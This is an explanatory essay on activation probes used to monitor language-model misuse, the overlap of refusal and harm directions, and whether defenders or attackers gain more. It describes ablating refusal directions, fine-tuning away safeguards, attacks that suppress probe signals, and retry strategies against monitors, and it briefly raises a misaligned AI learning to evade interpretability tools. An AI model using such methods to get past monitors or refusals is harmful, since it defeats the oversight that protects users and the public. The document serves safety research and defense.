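# Activation Probes and the Offense-Defense Balance in Language Model Safeguards

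## What a concept direction is and who can use it

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers to score some property of the text, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Companies that run large language models use probes to watch for misuse, because a probe needs very little compute compared with the model itself. The simplest kind of probe is essentially a single direction in the space of those numbers. People who download a model use closely related directions to stop it from declining requests, so the same research helps people build safeguards and remove them. Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends partly on the geometry of these directions and partly on who has a copy of the model.

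### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the steps inside one layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A part called attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, a second part transforms each position separately, and the model adds the output of both to the vector at that position. The vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. It is also called the hidden state or the residual stream.

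Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A request of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Only the last position has access to the whole request, because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones.

Training adjusts the model to predict text. Nobody assigns meanings to the 4,096 numbers, so whatever the activations come to encode is a by-product of that training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of training classifiers on activations to a run of studies between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers tested whether they could recover grammatical categories or sentence length from a given layer.

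### Why a concept can show up as a direction

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A concept direction is a direction in that space that separates examples with some property from examples without it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) begins with the best-known example, which uses vectors for single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so adding a single vector turns male words into their female counterparts. This pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

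Concept directions exist partly because of how a model chooses its next token. It compares its last activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, using a dot product, which measures how far the activation extends in the direction of that vector. Information can therefore affect the choice only if it is by then in a form that a dot product can detect. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs based on this idea cover only the last layer, whereas many probes read a layer near the middle. The evidence for concept directions in those middle layers is experimental.

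The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false, since researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak version, that models represent some features this way, has many confirmed cases but is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. A probe's accuracy can also depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that calling a feature a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. This matters for detecting misuse because "harmful" is a much less precise concept than who owns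 a stone. A direction that separates one collection of harmful requests from benign ones is evidence only about that collection.

Truth directions seem to generalize better in larger models. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied activations for simple true and false statements. In a 13-billion-parameter model, true and false claims of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and claims of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. A truth probe fitted on the first set would therefore tend to label true claims in the second set as false and false claims as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family, both sets separated along a common direction.

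Models may also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition, which *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews. If so, the concept directions overlap, and pushing along one can disturb others.

### The linear probe

A linear probe uses one direction and an offset:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. In an example with three-number activations, w = (0.8, 0.6, 0), b = 0, and the probe flags any score above a threshold of 1.5. The activation (2, 1, 0) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.2, so the probe flags it. The activation (0.5, 0.5, 1) scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7 and passes. Its third entry is the largest but does not affect the score, because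 the third weight is zero.

A real request has many tokens, so a monitor has to combine many scores. In the simplest design tested at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe averages w·h over all tokens. If the average passes the threshold, the provider can step in before the model continues its answer. The model already computes its activations to respond, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes, including designs more elaborate than the linear one, use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a second language model to judge the same request.

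Two common methods of finding w start by running labeled examples, say harmful and benign ones, through the model and collecting the activations. The difference of means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, which requires no training. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b step by step to reduce a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means depends only on the centers of the two classes, whereas logistic regression draws on every example and can find a better dividing line where the centers are a poor guide. The difference of means also leaves the offset b undetermined. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps the direction and fits only b by logistic regression.

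The two methods often produce nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the Llama model but 0.80 in the Qwen model, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

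### Thresholds and error rates

Any threshold involves a tradeoff between two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that a monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. For example, five benign requests might score 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8, and five harmful ones 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.9.

| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
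|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 2.1 | 0% | 60% |

Researchers can compare probes without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten requests above form 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign request, and the harmful one scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88.

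A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because harmful requests are rare. If a service receives a million requests and 100 are harmful, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,999 benign ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimizing a weighted combination of the two error rates, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic. False positives are hard to avoid when monitoring for cyberattacks, as they did, because a request from someone defending a network can look very much like one from an attacker.

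### Reading a direction and changing a model along it

The uses described so far only read the model's activations. Computing w·h doesn't change the model, so the user receives the same answer whether or not a probe is running. People can also use a direction to change the model, either by shifting its activations along the direction or by making a lasting edit to its weights. Both methods can add or remove a behavior, including the refusal of harmful requests.

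The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. For example, suppose harmful requests lie, on average, 2 units further than benign ones along a first axis and 1 unit further along a second. Within each class, the variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated. The difference of means is (2, 1). The best linear detector divides each entry by the variance on its axis, which gives (0.5, 4). This direction runs almost entirely along the second axis, where the gap between the classes is smaller but the noise is much lower. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the difference of means has an AUROC of about 0.81 and the adjusted direction about 0.94. The adjusted direction is the better detector, but the average difference between harmful and benign requests lies along the difference of means.

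Statisticians call the adjusted direction Fisher's discriminant, and logistic regression also estimates it when the noise is of this kind. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, borrows two terms from neuroimaging. It calls the detector a "filter", which marks where one can detect a concept, and the difference of means a "pattern", which marks where the concept is. In general, the two coincide only when the activations vary equally in all directions.

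Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well the same directions detect a concept and change a model's output. They tested a continuous range of directions, from a noise-adjusted detector to the plain difference of means, in three open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They held constant how much each push altered the models' predictions on unrelated text. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and the difference of means only 0.60–0.89. The order reversed when the directions were used to change answers on truthfulness, where the best detector had only 21–64% as much effect as the difference of means. On sentiment, the best detector changed outputs about as well as the difference of means, and directions in between did better than either, though much of that advantage disappeared when the texts used for detecting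 and for changing were alike. Marks and Tegmark had seen a version of this split three years earlier, when difference-of-means probes classified about as accurately as others but had a stronger effect on the models' outputs.

Sadeghi and Becker did not test harm or refusal, so their figures do not apply directly to safeguards. Still, the geometry suggests that a defender's probe and an attacker's direction need not be the same vector, even if both come from the same labeled examples. This difference alone gives a defender little protection, because anyone with the examples and the activations can compute either vector. Sadeghi and Becker also translated directions from one model to another. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while the difference of means kept 44–93% of its effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. If that held for harm, a monitor would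 transfer between models somewhat better than a modification would, but someone who already has a model's weights does not need to import a direction from another model.

### Who can do which

Both uses require white-box access, the ability to see a model's weights and activations and not just its text. Who has this access depends on how the developer released the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them.

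| | Read activations | Change the model | Decide whether a monitor runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User of a hosted model | No | No, apart from any retraining service on offer | No |
| Anyone with open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, on their own copy |

With a hosted model, the asymmetry favors the defender because the provider can score every exchange, while a user trying to evade the monitor has only the text to work with and can't see the score. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

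A company that serves an open-weight model from its own machines can run a probe on its customers' traffic, but a customer who objects can download the same model and run it without a monitor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, judge that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, that their use is harder to monitor, and that a release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. They also note that open weights let outside researchers look for flaws, and let people with few resources adapt a model to their own language or keep sensitive data on their own machines. In February 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the models that anyone can alter are not much weaker than the closed models that a provider can monitor. Theft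 could shrink the gap further, because a thief could run and alter a stolen closed model as freely as an open-weight one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how attack and defense compare in a domain, both in the resources each needs and in how often each succeeds. Bengio and colleagues say the balance shifts toward defenders when attacks take more resources or have less serious consequences, and toward attackers when the reverse happens. For language models, an attack is an attempt to get help with something harmful, and a defense is anything that prevents or catches such attempts. The defender's burden includes the computing bill and the benign users whom a monitor wrongly stops.

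Easy access to concept directions makes work easier for both the providers who monitor hosted models and the people who remove refusals from open ones. The question is which side it helps more, and whether that advantage lasts once the other side adapts.

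## Arguments about which side a shared tool favors

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, and activation probes are one of its tools. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Hobbhahn (2022) argued that most interpretability tools do more for safety than for harm, drawing an analogy to biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous in order to study it creates a definite threat but only a possible remedy. A broad-spectrum vaccine, which would protect against a whole family of viruses, has a better balance of risks because nobody has to find or build a dangerous strain to develop it. Ventilation and protective equipment are safer still.

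Hobbhahn thinks interpretability resembles the vaccine. A safety team can act on a finding at once, whereas a team building a stronger model still has to turn it into an improvement. The tools work on weak models as well as strong ones, and developers can use them during training, before deployment. Hobbhahn also thinks that safety, unlike progress in capabilities, more or less requires a detailed understanding of the network. The post makes an exception for findings about a single phenomenon, which may give defenders almost no advantage.

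The other side in this comparison is a laboratory making AI more capable. If it were instead a person who wants help with a crime, the point about speed would fail, because someone who holds a model's weights can apply a refusal direction as quickly as a provider can train a probe. The point about necessity would partly hold. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a little further training on harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. People with the weights could therefore remove refusals without knowing anything about concept directions. Providers could also monitor without probes, by having a second language model judge each request. For both sides, then, the shared tool mainly reduces the work involved, on every request for the provider and once per model for the attacker.

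The vaccine analogy also fails because a vaccine protects whoever receives it, wherever they go, while a monitor protects only the servers on which someone chooses to run it.

One commenter on the post replied that a tool posted online is also available to the adversary, by which the commenter meant a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI would probably have read the whole internet during training, so it would know how the tool works and what its users expect to see. The commenter wanted researchers to keep their best tools offline. Another reader pointed out that the post and the reply were about different threats. The reply applies only partly to misuse by humans. Human attackers can also read a paper that explains how to find a direction, but they still need access to a model's activations to use it.

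### Reversing an intervention

Another worry is that people can reverse a beneficial intervention on a model. If adding a vector to the activations strengthens a trait, subtracting it weakens the trait just as easily. A team that publishes a vector for making a model more cautious has therefore also published a way to make at least that model less cautious.

Reading has no such opposite, because reversing the sign of a probe's score gives a detector of benign requests, which is of no use to an attacker. The danger in publishing a probe is that it may reveal a direction someone can use to control the model, but Sadeghi and Becker's experiments showed that the best direction for detection is often a poor one for changing a model. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that some forms of reading need only a model's outputs and can help detect harmful versions of a model. Interventions always need white-box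 access, so the reversal argument is strong for open-weight models and weak for hosted ones.

### Who moves last

A provider can study past attacks and change its monitor, then respond again when attackers adapt. But the developer of an open-weight model acts only once, before release, and everyone else acts afterwards with access to the finished model.

Even a provider that hosts its model controls a given level of capability only temporarily. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can train a model that matches an older hosted one, and nobody has to monitor how it is used. Falling costs also help the biggest spenders, so new capabilities should still tend to appear first in their models.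 Providers that keep the weights of these models private can monitor how people use them.

The balance may also shift as both sides put in more effort. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who modeled this for several kinds of conflict in 2019, found that growing investment tends to favor attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. A toy model of a monitor shows why. Suppose the monitor has ten blind spots, each side finds any particular one with probability p, and the provider fixes all those it finds. The attacker needs a blind spot that the provider has missed. For any one of them the chance of that is p(1 − p), so the chance of having at least one is:

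1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given blind spot | Chance that the attacker has one to use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker until each finds half the blind spots, and after that it helps the defender. With open weights, the shift toward the defender never happens, because blind spots the developer finds after release can't be fixed in the copies already released. If the developer had a 90% chance of fixing each blind spot before release, an attacker who finds half of them has a 40% chance of having one that still works, and an attacker who finds all of them has a 65% chance.

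The toy model has a fixed number of blind spots, and fixing one never creates another. Those assumptions fit some software but are doubtful for a language model, which accepts any text. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) build on Garfinkel and Dafoe but are less hopeful about defense. They argue that attackers often start with an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less planning than covering them all. They also expect the balance to depend on who can use a system, how easily people can modify it and how its developer releases it. They offer a taxonomy but no measurements, though all three factors favor attackers when the weights are public.

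### Who can retry

Suppose each attempt to get past a monitor succeeds with probability 0.5%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.995^n

An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 39% chance of getting past the monitor at least once. If the provider closes the account after three attempts, the chance is about 1.5%. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from the limit on retries. An attacker could get back to about 39% by opening 34 accounts, so the defense then depends on how hard it is to open an account and whether the provider can link the accounts to one person.

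The provider also has to detect the failed attempts. If it detects only half of them and closes the account at the third detection, the attacker gets about six attempts on average and the chance of success doubles to about 3%.

When a model's weights are published, there is no account to close. Attackers can try as often as they like on their own machines, where nobody sees the failures. They can also change the model instead of looking for a request that works, so the 0.5% may not be the relevant number.

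The strong assumption that attempts are independent can make retrying look more or less effective than it is. If one attacker in 200 has a technique that always works and the others have none that works, the average success rate is still 0.5%, but retrying doesn't help anyone. Attackers who learn from failure do much better than the formula predicts. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1.8% in three attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. Closing accounts early therefore helps more against attackers who learn, because it also stops the learning. It helps less if attackers share what works, since a newcomer can then succeed on the first try.

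Assuming that monitors make unrelated mistakes can also overstate the defender's advantage. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. But two probes trained on the same examples and reading the same layer will probably miss many of the same requests, and in the worst case the second catches none of the requests that the first misses.

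### What stays secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is now a standard rule of security design. Designers assume that attackers will learn how a system works, so they keep secret only something small and easy to replace.

The principle partly addresses the worry about publishing interpretability tools. A provider can publish how it builds its probes while keeping secret the weights w, the offset b, the threshold and the activations of its own model. If an attacker learns the probe's weights, the provider can train a new probe, although one fitted to the same data may closely resemble the old one. Some designs add a secret key to the monitor.

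A probe's weights are a weaker secret than a cipher's key. A good key is random, so an attacker can't infer it from the encryption method. But a probe's direction depends on the concept it detects, so an attacker with similar examples and a similar open-weight model can build a rough imitation to study. Experiments would have to determine how much this helps the attacker. If the weights are open, the defender has no such secret to protect.

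### Who pays for mistakes

A failed attack on a hosted service can get the attacker's account closed and leaves a record that the provider can learn from, while a failed attack on the attacker's own machine just uses a little electricity.

The defender's false positives and false negatives harm different people. False positives affect benign users, and the provider receives complaints and loses customers as a result. Much of the harm from false negatives falls on people who never used the service. A provider that considered only its own revenue would therefore tend to set its threshold too high and let too many harmful requests through, unless it faced legal liability or reputational damage for the harm.

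If a provider closes accounts after three flags, a benign user who sends 100 requests to a monitor with a 1% false positive rate has about an 8% chance of losing their account. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 0.015%, or one or two users in 10,000. A provider that wants to limit retries strictly therefore needs a very low false positive rate, or a person to review each case before the account closes. These figures assume that false positives are independent, but they would probably cluster on people such as security researchers and toxicologists, whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

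### Limits on filters weaker than the model

A monitor that uses little compute can also fail in ways that more training data cannot fix. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved limits on filters, which are separate programs that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. A revised version appeared as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

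Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads each request before the model does and runs much faster than the model. The filter's designers can send the model test requests while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it is in use. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful requests for it, such that no filter of this kind can tell the two kinds of request apart.

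The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, problems that are quick to set but take a long and predictable time to solve. In the classic version, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. A model with enough time can therefore work out something that a filter with much less time can't. The gap is usually stated as t steps for the model against t^ε for the filter, with ε between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5, a filter limited to a million steps can't solve a puzzle that takes a trillion.

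How much this matters in practice is unclear, because the proof establishes only that "there is some model" for which the result holds. Ball and colleagues construct a model for the proof, and in the 2025 version they acknowledge that its behavior may look contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed only theoretical. They also argue that an outside body imposing a filter needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that a filter falls short. This second argument applies less to a provider, which only has to guard its own model.

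Two of their other results cover stronger filters under specific conditions. If the model cooperates with the attacker, for example through a shared secret key, even a filter with far more computing time than the model can fail. Filters that read the model's answers can also fail, whatever their speed relative to the model within practical limits, but the proof uses a measure of harm that neither the filter nor the model can evaluate. That measure fits harm that appears only later, such as the long-term effects of a business plan, better than it fits a request for a weapon.

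Events in late 2026 raised the question of whether the theorem's assumptions still hold. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is false. Ball and colleagues do not rely on that hypothesis, but they do assume time-lock puzzles and one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The classic time-lock puzzle would fail if someone found a fast way to factor n, and rumors spread in November that AI had broken RSA, an encryption system that depends on factoring being hard. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that those claims were false.

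Anthropic did publish four papers on lattice-based encryption, which uses a different kind of mathematics. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two encryption standards, though they pose no immediate threat to either, and the other three support the security of such systems. These papers matter to the theorem because a large quantum computer would break the classic time-lock puzzle, and lattice problems are a leading candidate to replace it. So the assumptions still stand, but they have had less scrutiny than most of cryptography. In *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, Guan and Montgomery note that little theoretical work exists on functions that parallel computing can't speed up, even though time-lock puzzles depend on them.

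The theorem does not appear to cover activation probes. Ball and colleagues don't discuss them, but their filter works outside the model, whereas a probe reads what the model has already computed. Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine (*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, 2025) that they had started by asking whether people can align models "externally without understanding how they work inside". They concluded that people can't, and that filtering takes access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model itself uses. A probe has that access, and even a tiny one can draw on all the computation the model used to understand the request.

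That removes one proof that a probe must fail, but it doesn't prove that a probe will work. A model could understand a request and represent the harm in a form that a linear probe can't read. A probe could also run too early. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it has to spread any long calculation over many tokens. If understanding a request takes such a calculation, a probe that scores only the request would run before the model had worked out what it meant. To benefit from the model's understanding, the probe has to keep scoring while the model reasons and answers.

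Experiments so far add little on this point. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested several filters on open-weight and hosted models, giving the filters increasing budgets. Harmful output fell and then leveled off above zero for every model and filter. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remainder may be measurement error. The filter they describe as inspired by white-box access used a risk score, the length of the answer and a confidence estimate, but did not read activations, so the leveling-off is not evidence about probes.

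### White-box access for auditors

If outside filters have built-in limits, people who check a company's safeguards from outside face similar limits. Ball and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend that government auditors have access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues made a broader case two years earlier. As of early 2024, they knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone much beyond sending it requests and reading the answers.

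They argue that such black-box audits miss too much. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible requests, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't examine the filters separately from the model, so it may be unclear whether the model refused a request or a monitor blocked it. The same uncertainty hampers attackers on a hosted service, so keeping a monitor secret helps protect it but also makes it hard for outsiders to verify.

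Auditors with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently, study the mechanisms behind them, and retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities it normally doesn't show. They could also measure how many harmful requests a probe misses when the attacker knows its weights. A safeguard that survives that test gives more assurance than one tested only against attackers who could see nothing but text. Casper and colleagues mostly compare what each kind of access makes possible, and don't measure how many more flaws a white-box audit finds.

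One objection is that giving more people the weights raises the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's system but can't copy the parameters. In their comparison, auditors lose no other technique that full white-box access allows. An auditor could then use an attacker's strongest methods without the weights leaving the provider.

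## Laboratory studies of whether refusal and harm share a direction

Later studies mostly found that models represent harm and refusal along two related directions that can vary separately, though early results seemed to point to a single direction. If the two shared a direction, an attacker who removed it to suppress refusals would also erase the signal that a harm probe reads.

### The single-direction result

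Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in the chat models they studied depended largely on one direction. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

It was less clear what the direction represented. Arditi and colleagues found it by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this comparison mixes harm with refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces the overlap by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The two groups probably still differ somewhat in harm, because models are more likely to refuse the more blatant requests.

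### Several refusal directions with a shared part

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 sets of refusals in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The refused requests ranged from hate speech and help with crimes to questions too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. For each set, they computed a direction from 32 requests of that kind and 32 benign ones.

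In the Gemma model, directions from different samples of the same set had an average cosine similarity above 0.95. Directions from different sets typically had a similarity of 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The differences between sets are therefore too large to be sampling noise.

A similarity of 0.5 suggests a large shared component, but part of the similarity may come from the method, because 10 of the 11 directions use the same pool of benign prompts. If the benign activations and two other groups are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign group to the other two then have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even if those two groups have nothing in common.

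The behavioral evidence for a shared component is better. Pushing Gemma's activations along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of benign ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues saw much the same tradeoff at weaker strengths. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many components, only a few of them active at once. A small core of these components recurred across the 11 sets, while many others appeared in only one or a few.

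The choice of direction did affect the reason the model gave for refusing. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in all 25 of its test refusals. The pattern was weaker in the Llama model, where the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that separate directions for missing knowledge and for safety led models to give different reasons for refusing.

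When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety, so a single direction does not fully explain refusal. The remaining refusals give a defender little protection, because declining vague questions does not hinder someone who wants help with a crime.

### Evidence that harm is separate from refusal

Chat software wraps each request in a template that adds a few marker tokens after the user's last word. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. They looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

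The model's activations grouped by harm at the last token of the request and by refusal a few tokens later, at the end of the template. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to harmless requests that it also answered at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was about 0.1.

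Pushing along either direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another way to distinguish them. They described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, pushing along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

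The result for the harm direction is more convincing than the result for the refusal direction. A vector that merely promoted refusing words would not have produced "Certainly", which is the opposite of a refusal, but it would have produced "No" whether or not the model judged the request harmful. The refusal direction changed the answer to "No" even for a request about making a bomb. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting whatever refusing words fit the context.

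Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated this test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. The harm direction flipped 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a Llama model, it flipped 23% at first but none in a stricter rerun that included random directions for comparison.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, found a similar split using closely matched prompts, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and the same plan for tomatoes. They computed a harm direction for each of 11 risk categories and removed the part it shared with a general harm direction. In a Qwen model, pushing activations along the remaining direction for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but led to refusals in only 1.0% of cases. For illegal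 activity, the figures were 5.1 points and 7.1%.

The refusal and harm directions are still connected. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers. Park and colleagues showed that being perpendicular at one layer does not make two signals independent. Their category directions had no general harm component at the layer where they added them, but usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers.

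Reblitz-Richardson measured the connection between harm and refusal in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by swapping parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping only the harm direction reproduced about a third of the full effect on the refusal signal, so refusal in this model seems to depend partly on harm and partly on other information. But OLMo-3 is a weak test case because it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests. In a Llama model, refusal drew on broader moral content, and suppressing refusal also lowered the model's accuracy at moral judgments from 75% to 60%.

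The measured similarity can also depend heavily on the method. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson obtained a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in one comparison and 0.977 in another. The higher figure came from directions computed at the same token from overlapping examples, which makes a high similarity almost inevitable.

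### Models that comply while their activations show harm

If a model represents harm and refusal along separate directions, it can stop refusing while its activations still show that it recognizes harm. Suppose activations have a harm coordinate followed by a refusal coordinate, with harmful requests at (3, 3) and benign ones at (0, 0). A probe that uses only the harm coordinate has weights w = (1, 0) and might use a threshold of 1.5. If someone trains the model to stop refusing, harmful requests move to (3, 0), and the probe still scores them 3 and flags them.

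A probe fitted by the difference of means on the original model would be less robust. Its direction would be (1, 1), up to scale, with a threshold of 3, halfway between the two classes. The scores of harmful requests would drop from 6 to 3, exactly at the threshold, so the probe would miss many of them.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97–98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Probes in late layers still separated harmful requests from benign ones with an AUROC above 0.97, about as well as before. But Tian and colleagues fitted new probes to the altered models, so the result doesn't show that a probe fitted before this training would have kept working.

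Refusal is a less reliable signal to monitor. Tian and colleagues looked at 32 requests for which one altered model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, the model began to decline and then produced harmful content.

Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation falls in the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsafe content. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past a Qwen model's refusals, Latent Guard identified 75% as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%. The comparison does not measure false positives, because all of these prompts were harmful.

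Chua and colleagues tested three kinds of attack and found that one suppressed the refusal signal, another suppressed the harm signal, and the third suppressed both. A monitor that reads only the request could therefore miss some of these attacks. The harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for two of the attacks and moderately for the third, so a monitor that also reads the answer could catch attacks it missed in the request. They used the finding to train models in which the two signals rise together.

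This separation mainly helps providers of hosted models, who control whether a monitor runs. A provider that lets customers retrain a model could still detect harmful requests after retraining has weakened the model's refusals.

### How far the results depend on prompts and models

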